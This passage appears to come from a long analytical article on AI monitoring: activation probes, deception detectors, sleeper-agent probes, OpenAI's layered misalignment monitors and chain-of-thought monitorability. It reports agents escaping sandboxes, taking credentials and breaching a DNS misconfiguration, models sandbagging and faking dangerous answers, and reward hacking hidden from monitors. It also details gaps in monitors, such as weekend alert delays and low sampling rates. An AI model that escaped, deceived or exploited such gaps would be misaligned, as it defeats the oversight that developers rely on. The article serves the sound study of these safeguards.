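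How the operator responds to a flag matters at least as much. If a flag ends the session, the looser setting interrupts about one harmless session in eleven and the stricter one about one in eighteen, and either rate would be too high for most products. If a flag only sends the session to a second check, as in the cascades at Anthropic and Google, the same rates are unremarkable. Anthropic's probe, for example, sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier.

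Suppose the second check catches 90% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. From the looser setting's 8,785 flags, it would confirm about 85 bad sessions and 87 harmless ones. Roughly half of the final alarms would be correct, up from one in 93, and the second check would have run on less than 9% of the traffic. From the stricter setting's flags, it would confirm about 84 bad sessions and 55 harmless ones, so 60% of the alarms would be correct.

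That 1% is probably too low. The harmless sessions that reach the second check are the ones the probe wrongly flagged, and whatever caused the probe's error may cause the same error in the second check. If the second check wrongly flagged 5% of them, only about 16% of the final alarms from the looser setting would be correct. An operator therefore has to measure the second check's error rate on sessions the probe has flagged, because the rate on ordinary traffic will be too low. Bad sessions that the probe misses never reach the second check, so the whole system catches about 85% of bad sessions, less than either stage catches alone.

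### "Internal thoughts"

Goodfire made a much larger claim for its technology in April 2025, when it announced that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes the company's Ember platform as decoding a model's neurons to give "direct, programmable access to its internal thoughts". Ember was a general platform for inspecting and altering models, so the phrase doesn't describe the Baseten probes, but it does show how Goodfire presented the science behind its products to customers. By its next funding round, in February 2026, Goodfire was using more modest language and listed "inference-time monitors", which run while a model is answering, among the uses of its platform.

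The Kimi K3 figures measure how well the probe's flags match someone's labels, so they support only a performance claim. They would be the same whether the probe had detected a thought or a tool's error message that tends to appear when an agent is about to cut corners.

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued in the 2025 announcement that no one knows how to fix AI models because no one understands the mechanisms by which they fail. This is a reasonable argument for interpretability research but an odd one for selling a probe, because a probe's score doesn't explain why an agent misbehaved.

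Fireworks AI, which also hosts open models, writes about Kimi K3 in similar terms. It applied the Jacobian Lens, a trained probe that Anthropic researchers introduced. The probe uses the activations at a given layer to estimate which words the model is likely to produce, before it writes any. Fireworks presents this as a look inside a model mid-"thought", but defines what it found more narrowly, as vocabulary associated with the final output that a fitted lens can recover. People can check this narrower claim about words against what the model goes on to write.

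### When the model changes and the probe does not

A company that sells a probe for someone else's model doesn't control when that model changes. The developer may release a new version, and customers often fine-tune open models (train them further on their own data). The model's activations may then change while the probe's weights w and constant b stay the same.

The toy probe from earlier shows that a small shift in activations can change the gate's decision. With w = (1.5, 0.5), b = −1 and h = (2, −1), the probe's score was 1.5, which converts to 0.82. This was above the threshold of 0.7, so the gate acted. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations for the same text to (1.5, −1). The score drops to 0.75, which converts to 0.68, so the gate lets the text through.

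This can happen even if the model's behavior doesn't change. If someone swaps the two entries of h and the matching weights in the next layer, the model gives the same answers as before, because the next layer undoes the swap. But the probe now reads (−1, 2), so its score falls to −1.5 and its output falls from 0.82 to 0.18. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't swap entries this neatly and often changes activations only slightly, so an old probe may well keep working, but tests of the model's answers can't establish that it will. Two models trained separately from scratch each need their own probe, because nothing ties an entry in one to the same entry in the other.

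To repair the probe after an update, a developer can run the existing labelled examples through the new model and refit the probe, which takes little compute. This works well when the labels describe the text itself, because a request for a bomb recipe is still one after the update. It works less well when the labels describe what the model did. The new model would be reading the old model's misbehaviour in those transcripts, and its activations may differ from those it would have when misbehaving itself. To monitor agents, someone therefore has to collect and label new sessions from the updated model, which takes more work than refitting the probe. Fine-tuning by customers adds to this work because each customer may have a different model.

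### The same model on different machines

Scores can shift even when the model's weights haven't changed. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, numbers between 256 and 512 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

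Hardware usually keeps running totals at higher precision than this, which makes the discrepancies much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The order of the additions can depend on the type of chip, on how many chips share the model, and on how many other customers' requests the host is processing at the time. A host may also quantise the model, or store its weights with fewer bits, to save memory. Quantising changes the activations more than the order of additions does, and it changes them in the same way every time.

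Small random differences can change decisions only for sessions that score close to the threshold. If 0.5% of sessions are that close, at most 500 decisions in 100,000 can flip, compared with the 5,495 false alarms that the stricter Kimi K3 setting would produce anyway. Quantisation could change more decisions, because it can shift scores in the same direction across all traffic. A vendor that retested only the AUROC could miss such a shift.

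The random differences matter more for agents. A tiny change in the numbers can change a single word, after which the agent may call a different tool and the rest of the session may differ. An investigator who reruns a flagged task may then get a harmless session and a low score even if nothing is wrong with the probe. To examine a disputed flag, the investigator needs the original transcript, the scores the host recorded and the settings under which the model ran. The operator also has to set the threshold using scores from the configuration that will serve customers, including its chips, number format and usual load, because a threshold set on the probe maker's machines may not give the same error rates there.

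## Probes that claim to detect deception

A buyer who doubts a vendor's "bad session" labels can ask people to read some of the sessions, but that works less well for deception. If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the sentence looks the same whether the model is mistaken, playing a part or trying to mislead someone. Most definitions separate these cases by what the model believes and intends, so calling a probe a deception detector makes a claim about the model's internal state.

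People want deception probes because they worry about models that behave well whenever people are checking. Checking such a model's outputs would not reveal a problem, but a signal from its activations might. Two early results suggested that this signal was easy to find.

### Apollo's probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* in 2025. They trained their probe on pairs like the blue-whale example, in which only the instruction differs between the honest and the deceptive version. The researchers inserted the statement that follows the instruction as though the model had written it. They left the statement's ending out of the training data, so the probe got "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest". This stopped the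 probe from learning to tell true sentences from false ones.

One deception probe learned from fragments of factual sentences, but its test scenarios were very different. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, with 95% to 99% of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues' probes for malicious requests had failed when the dataset changed, but this probe still worked on insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu cite the result to argue that probes can supply evidence about hidden objectives that tests of behaviour can't.

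Researchers who use this method set the probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to a set of everyday instructions. That rate is weak evidence of how often the probe flags honest answers that resemble deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites follow-up work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play.

The detection rate also depended on an apparent mistake in the code. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match the published performance only by copying a step in the released code that differed from Apollo's described method. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should come from those averages. The code instead set the threshold at the score that 99% of individual tokens across all the everyday answers fell below.

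For example, suppose 970 of 1,000 everyday answers have 100 tokens each, with no token scoring above 0.2, and the other 30 have five tokens each, with every token scoring 0.6. The short answers contribute only 150 of the 97,150 tokens, less than 1%, so the pooled threshold is at most 0.2 and the probe flags all 30 of them. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 3%, but the operator believes it is 1%.

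The detection rate in Apollo's role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2% when the threshold was set correctly. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, so the probe must have flagged more than 1% of everyday answers. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

A detection rate of 73% would still make a useful alarm, but the probe does worse on other lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe with Apollo's default instructions on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The average AUROC was 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the AUROC was 0.374, because the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies.

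The team then trained 2,000 probes to find out which design choices mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer, training facts and choice of tokens together accounted for about 6%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on those MASK questions to 0.697. The team advises organisations to choose a probe for the kind of deception they are concerned about.

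The single instruction pair that did best on separate data gave an average AUROC of 0.721 across the ten collections. Choosing the best pair for each collection after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the collection being tested scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deceptive examples are therefore easy to separate from honest ones within nearly every collection, but no single probe did this well across all of them, which is hard to reconcile with one shared signal for deception.

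### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

The sleeper-agent detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2024 looks even better. The trigger in their main experiment was the year. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. One version of the detector needed only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and the same question with the answer "yes". Subtracting the activations for one from those for the other gives a direction:

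v = h("no") − h("yes")

The detector's score for a new prompt is v·h, where h comes from the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code. This version had an AUROC of 0.993.

Some control experiments support the detector. It detected nothing in a Claude model without the sleeper training, and it didn't respond to the year alone, since questions unrelated to coding scored much the same in 2023 and 2024. Other controls make it look less special. Questions that had an obviously true answer but nothing to do with danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

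MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the training that created the sleeper agents might have made the signal unusually strong. They left open whether it would exist in a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it. Anthropic's post says that the experiments reveal little about what such a model would look like.

### Labelling a single lie

Both results depend on someone knowing which responses were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can label with confidence. (Chughtai had worked on Apollo's probe.) By strategic deception they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To label the Sydney answer as deceptive in this sense, a researcher has to establish four things:

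1. The answer is false.
2. The model believes something else, for instance that the capital is Canberra.
3. It still believes this when it answers "Sydney".
4. It answers "Sydney" in order to mislead someone.

Researchers can check whether a model's answer is false against a reference such as an atlas. To find out what the model believes, they usually ask the question again in a neutral setting. But the prompt that produces the false answer may also change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. They found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this and concluded that the prompt seemed to have changed what it believed about itself. The effect went away when they used the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. Researchers who label "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore conclude that a probe missed a lie when it was correct not to flag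 the statement.

Intent is harder to establish than belief. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but it may have learned only a reflex, much as a stick insect fools birds without planning to. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitor, but a habit of writing harsher summaries for those applicants would have fooled it too. To tell a habit from a plan, a researcher has to change what the audience knows and see whether the model adapts.

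Assistants have also tended not to deceive unprompted, so researchers often write scenes that call for deception. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent covering up an incident at a secure facility. The president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, adding stage directions in which it snapped to attention and held his gaze. MASK labels this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction. When they asked it who would send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same weakness, since its prompt gives the model a name, Alpha, and an elaborate persona.

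A probe trained on staged lies might still detect real ones, as Smith and colleagues accept. They object that nobody can test this without some real lies, and a developer needs that test before halting a release because of an alarm.

### Weaker definitions and written plans

Researchers can make labelling easier by ignoring intent and looking for any statement that the model believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues define lying this way, but they still have to establish what the model believes. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), goes further and defines deception by its effects, as a signal that leads the receiver to act in ways that benefit the sender. But its formal definition also requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, so applying it still requires knowing what the model believes.

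Researchers can also use the chain of thought to label responses as deceptive. If a model writes that it will tell the user "Sydney" to throw them off, there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. But every lie in such a test set comes with a written plan, so a probe that only detects language about lying would appear to detect deception very well. Cooney and colleagues point out a more general problem. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that someone already knows how to detect.

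Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In one part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for lie detectors, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice science question will help build a bioweapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gets the question right in other settings. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies, though some of those disagreements may be the checker's mistakes. On an earlier version of this test, Smith and colleagues found that a Gemma model often gave the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive them.

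### Lies trained into a model

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. One version believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". If the user asks about their own gender, though, it claims not to know. The team kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the newer Qwen model acted on the gender belief 78% of the time.

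The team ran three detectors on these lies and on lies that a prompt had asked for. The first was a probe of Apollo's design. The second, the team's own, asks the model "did you lie?" and uses the activations at its yes or no. In its training data, a "yes" always followed a lie, but a "no" could follow either an honest answer or a lie that the model was defending, so the word alone didn't fully separate lies from honest answers. The third asks 50 unrelated questions after a suspected lie and uses the probabilities the model assigns to yes and no. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance.

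| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the Apollo-style probe flagged 1% of honest answers in both tests, its balanced accuracies imply that it caught about 71% of the prompted lies and 5% of the trained ones. Its AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies means it still scores a trained lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time. Part of the drop in detection therefore comes from using a threshold set on everyday chat.

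Training doesn't fully explain the drop. When the team put the gender belief in a prompt instead, the Apollo-style probe still did no better than chance, so it seems to miss this kind of lie whether the belief comes from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the team had used that reasoning to select the lies.

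The results for prompted lies are more encouraging. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models. But nobody knows whether this holds for lies learned in training. Even the trained lies may be easier to detect than natural ones, because each model learned them by being trained to repeat, without instructions, what it had done when instructed.

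### A probe that depended on one tag

An unreviewed 2026 forum post by a single author audits three probes. The author built one of them to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. It separated monitored from unmonitored prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompt cut that to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference. The author concluded that the probe was detecting the prompt's text, not the model's internal state.

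The drop alone doesn't establish this. The model relied on that tag to infer whether anyone was monitoring it. Without the tag, the two kinds of prompt carry the same information about monitoring, so even a perfect probe for awareness of monitoring would fall to 0.50. A better test would be to convey the same information in different words and check whether the probe still works. Another result provides stronger evidence, because removing the probe's direction from the activations didn't remove the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

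The audit also covered Apollo's probe, which beat a classifier based on surface features of the text, on a different dataset from the one Apollo had used for tuning. But Apollo had not published a test of whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model does. The author's verdict was insufficient evidence, which is weaker than saying the probe failed. (The third probe, for refusals, was there to check that the audit could confirm a good one, and it largely did.)

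### Faked answers to dangerous requests

The best evidence for deception probes comes from a setting where checks on outputs fail. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some models tend to answer dangerous requests with convincing fakes instead of refusing. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, explained how to make Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12, neither of which exists. When the team told models to produce fakes like this, the responses fooled all eight automated judges of harmful content that they tested.

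The team used Apollo's method to train probes on three open models with about 32 billion parameters. The probes flagged more than 99% of the faked answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. That comparison is weak on its own, because only the faked answers followed an instruction to deceive.

One experiment addresses this weakness using maths problems with harmful themes. The model was instructed to give deliberately wrong answers. Sometimes it solved the problem anyway, and sometimes it gave a wrong answer to a problem that it could solve in harmless wording. The instruction was the same in both cases, so a probe that detected only the instruction couldn't distinguish the two kinds of answer.

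The QwQ-32B probe separated deceptive answers from honest ones with an F1 score of 96%, where F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Probes on the other two large models scored 73% and 80%, and those on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored below 30%. These figures are for each model's best layer, so they somewhat overstate the probes' performance. The team also trained a version of QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths problems incorrectly without being instructed to, and the probe still distinguished its deceptive answers from its honest ones. Shifting QwQ-32B's activations along the probe's direction changed how often the model deceived. The forum audit found that this kind of evidence was missing for Apollo's probe.

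This is good evidence that a probe can track whether a model is actually deceiving. But these probes also scored the model's written reasoning, in which models often spelled out the plan to deceive. GPT-5, given the same reasoning, matched the probe on QwQ-32B and did slightly better on the other two large models. In models whose written reasoning was not faithful to what they did, the probes gave no useful signal, yet people most want a probe for a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues have shown that, for models that do write their plans down, a probe that needs little compute can do about as well as a far larger monitor.

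### An alarm is worth more than silence

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will help auditors decide where to look. The strong hope is that they will support statements such as that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, and an auditor puts the chance that this is a lie at 10%. If the Apollo-style probe catches 71% of such lies, with a 1% false-alarm rate, the lack of an alarm lowers that chance to 3.2%, which is enough for the 95% statement. If the probe catches only 5%, as it seems to with trained lies, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance only to 9.6%. An alarm would still raise it to 36%, because the probe flags lies five times as often as honest answers.

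The evidence is therefore consistent with the weak hope and with performance claims about particular scenarios at checked thresholds. The maths experiment gives some support to the internal claim, but only for models that write out their plans. The absence claim, that a model is honest if the probe doesn't flag it, has no support. Supporting it would require measuring how often the probe detects lies that the model was neither prompted nor trained to tell, and nobody has a verified collection of such lies.

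## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents by activations and written reasoning

A company that monitors its own agents can avoid some of the problems of labelling lies. If an agent breaks out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software safely), the network logs record the escape whatever the agent believed or intended. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI describes a system that combines such logs with two signals about a model's internal state: its activations and its chain of thought. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer wants, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test.

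OpenAI had expanded the system after an incident in July. During a test of hacking skills, agents built on an internal research model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a press report on the new system, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of servers at the AI model host Hugging Face, and obtained credentials there. OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour on those tests.

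### Four layers of review

OpenAI numbers the layers from 0 to 3, and each uses more compute per case than the one before. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe them as follows:

- At layer 0, activation probes look for worrying patterns. OpenAI set them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts false alarms as the price. A random 5% of the traffic they don't flag goes on to layer 1 as well.
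- At layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
- At layer 2, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.
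- At layer 3, which OpenAI reserves for sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI may use probes to stop an agent as well as to choose what to review. *Research and releases*, OpenAI's list of its recent work, says an article on training activation classifiers describes monitors that help "detect and interrupt policy-violating behavior in real time". OpenAI's description of the four layers gives no detection rates, as Diario TI points out, so readers can't tell how much the probes miss.

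Traffic from reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most advanced models, in which a model tries tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1. So does internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. That could mean that probes set to flag almost anything would flag so much of this work that screening it would save little, or that OpenAI doesn't trust them to clear it. Monitoring of this traffic therefore depends on what a language model can find in a transcript.

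The layer 1 reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested the system before the expansion and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September, the automated layers now cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model runs tools. Human attention is much more limited. Top-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes where OpenAI has switched paging on, but false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for all work. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic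 reach staff during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

A reduced version monitors customers' use of the most capable models with tools, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the customer's setup allows, it can pause a conversation and prompt the user to review what happened, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team.

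### A replay and a live escape

To test the expanded system, OpenAI ran its current monitors over the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene.

The monitors had already caught a real breach in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The model exploited a misconfiguration to connect through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes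 later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation.

The live detection is better evidence than the replay, although the replay concerns the much more serious July incident. OpenAI expanded its monitors because of that incident, and it uses recorded incidents to test them. The replay result is therefore closer to a probe's score on familiar data than on new data.

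A replay that contains only an incident also can't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm every half-hour regardless of what the agents did would have matched the published result. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to also replay ordinary sessions and report how often the same monitors at the same settings raised an alarm. False alarms are the reason OpenAI doesn't page people at night, so their rate affects how the monitors can be used.

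The replay also uses a fixed recording of the July agents, which acted with no misalignment monitors running. Agents under observation might have written or done something different. The replay also doesn't test what happens after an alert. The July incident began during an evaluation, and under the paging rules that Diario TI reports, an alert from an evaluation early on a Saturday could go unread for about 48 hours, longer than the 30 hours gained in the replay. Some critical alerts can already pause the work automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would help more with weekend alerts than a faster monitor would.

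In September, by contrast, nobody had picked the case in advance, and the alarm arrived among any others the system produced that day. A person looked at it within minutes, so alarms from this traffic were presumably rare enough for staff to take seriously. However, OpenAI may know about this escape only because its monitors caught it, and it might not know about an escape they missed. Even if this was the only escape, one detection in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The escape also happened in frontier training, the only work with round-the-clock paging.

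OpenAI has tested its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts too. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol, which explains part of the gap.

Neither the replay nor the September case requires a claim about the model's internal state. An agent that goes outside its sandbox leaves traces in its tool calls and in the network logs, and a monitor can detect them without determining why the agent went outside.

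### What a random 5% sample can establish

In the cascades for Claude and Gemini, the second stage never receives requests that the probe scores low. OpenAI addresses this weakness by sending a random 5% of unflagged traffic to layer 1, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes flag 10% of traffic, the sample modestly raises the share that layer 1 reads, from 10% to 14.5%.

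Suppose the probes pass 1,000,000 items, layer 1 reviews a random 50,000 of them, and it finds nothing bad. If the million contained M bad items, each had a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stayed out is about

0.95^M

For M = 60, this is 4.6%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the probes missed no more than about 60 bad items in the million. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for this calculation. When a sample of n items contains no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad items is about 3/n, which here is 3/50,000, or 60 in a million.

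Whether 60 misses is a small number depends on how many bad items the probes caught. If they correctly flagged 900 over the same period, their detection rate was at least about 94%. If they correctly flagged only 20, the rate could have been as low as 25%, because the clean sample doesn't rule out 60 misses among 80 bad items. Operators who publish the bound should also publish the number of confirmed catches, so that readers can estimate the detection rate on real traffic.

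The sample is much worse at stopping any particular incident. A single bad item has a 5% chance of being reviewed. If an incident is spread over 100 items, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them is reviewed, though perhaps too late. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations fell within that part. At that rate, the chance of reviewing at least one item from a 100-item incident is only 18%.

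The bound also applies only to the model and traffic of that period, and only if the reviewer recognises every bad item it reads. If the reviewer recognises half of them, the bound doubles to about 120 per million, and if it recognises a tenth, the bound rises to about 600 per million. If the reviewer can't recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, a clean sample of any size provides no evidence about it.

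An unauthorised login is usually recognisable from the agent's actions, but deliberately poor work on a test may look exactly like an honest failure unless the agent writes down what it is doing. For this kind of misbehaviour, the bound is only as reliable as the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals what drives its behaviour.

### Hints, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers can test that assumption by supplying the cause of a model's answer themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so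 39% of the time.

In the hint experiment, most of the models' reasoning was not faithful, meaning that it did not report the true causes of their answers. But a model can use a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. An agent is more likely to need written notes for a task with many steps, such as breaking into a server. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that chains of thought leave things out, but weaker evidence that they would leave out a complicated plan.

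OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies a related but less demanding property, monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Incomplete reasoning can still give a monitor enough information to do this. For example, a model might never mention a hint it was given, yet settle on the hinted answer so abruptly that a reader guesses something outside the reasoning influenced it.

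The study has 13 evaluations of three types, across 24 environments. Intervention tests work like the hint experiment, which helped inspire them. The researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests check whether a monitor can identify how the model solved a problem that has few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Outcome tests check whether a monitor can use the model's reasoning or actions to predict behaviour that researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

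Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, score the results with a metric called g-mean², the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, because its false-alarm rate is 100%, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25. Because the score is a product, a monitor must both catch bad cases and avoid false alarms to score high.

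In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is telling users what they want to hear. Asking the model a follow-up question after the task, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also improved monitorability. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the model's answer without the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming with users but disclose more in their chain of thought.

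With these measurements, OpenAI tested the assumption its reviewers depend on, and it deserves credit for doing so and for publishing unflattering results. Outsiders can repeat much of the work because OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the metric in April 2026.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a corrective filter that makes the intervention results more robust to cases dominated by random variation in a model's answers. Answers vary from one run to the next, with or without a hint. If a model picks answer B in 50% of runs without a hint and 55% with one, it would have given most of its B answers in the hinted runs anyway, so a monitor is not wrong to find no trace of the hint in them.

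The metric gives the same score, 0.8, to a monitor that catches 80% of bad cases with no false alarms and to one that catches all of them but also flags 20% of harmless cases. An operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless could use the first monitor but would probably have to switch off the second.

A new model can also score lower than an old one without being harder to monitor. Suppose an old model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and a monitor with no false alarms catches 90 of them. A new model cheats on only ten, and the monitor catches five. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the number of undetected cheats has halved from ten to five. Cheating may be hard to spot on those ten tasks, and the monitor may have caught the old model on only five of them too. OpenAI now lists a follow-up, *Beyond g-mean²*, which recommends comparing matched pairs and measuring "post-control risk"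 alongside the original metric. In this example, comparing the models on the same ten tasks would show no change in monitorability, and counting the undetected cheats would show an improvement.

### How training changes what a model writes

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations described the ability to monitor written reasoning as new and fragile (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). It is fragile largely because nothing in the usual training process requires a model's reasoning to be readable or complete.

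OpenAI expects a model's chain of thought to be useful if reinforcement learning rewards only the final result. The model then has no incentive to hide anything in its reasoning, and thinking that helps it reach the result should tend to appear there. The model's incentives change if the developer starts to grade the reasoning.

Suppose an agent solves a hard coding task honestly in 20% of attempts, and can always pass by cheating. The developer sets the reward to zero whenever a monitor detects the agent writing about cheating. Honest attempts then average a reward of 0.2, cheating with a written plan gets 0, and cheating without one gets 1, so training favours cheating without writing about it. OpenAI has observed this in agents that kept exploiting rewards while their reasoning no longer showed it.

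OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers its misalignment monitors, and it keeps the example in the training data. This protects the monitor, but if the cheating earned a reward, training keeps reinforcing it until someone fixes the task. Developers who adjust a training recipe until the monitors flag fewer examples could also inadvertently choose recipes that make models' reasoning less revealing, even though no individual example was penalised.

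The policy is also hard to carry out. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI has accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it still aims to avoid this and is working on better internal processes to prevent more incidents.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability when OpenAI first measured its effect. In two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI noted that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

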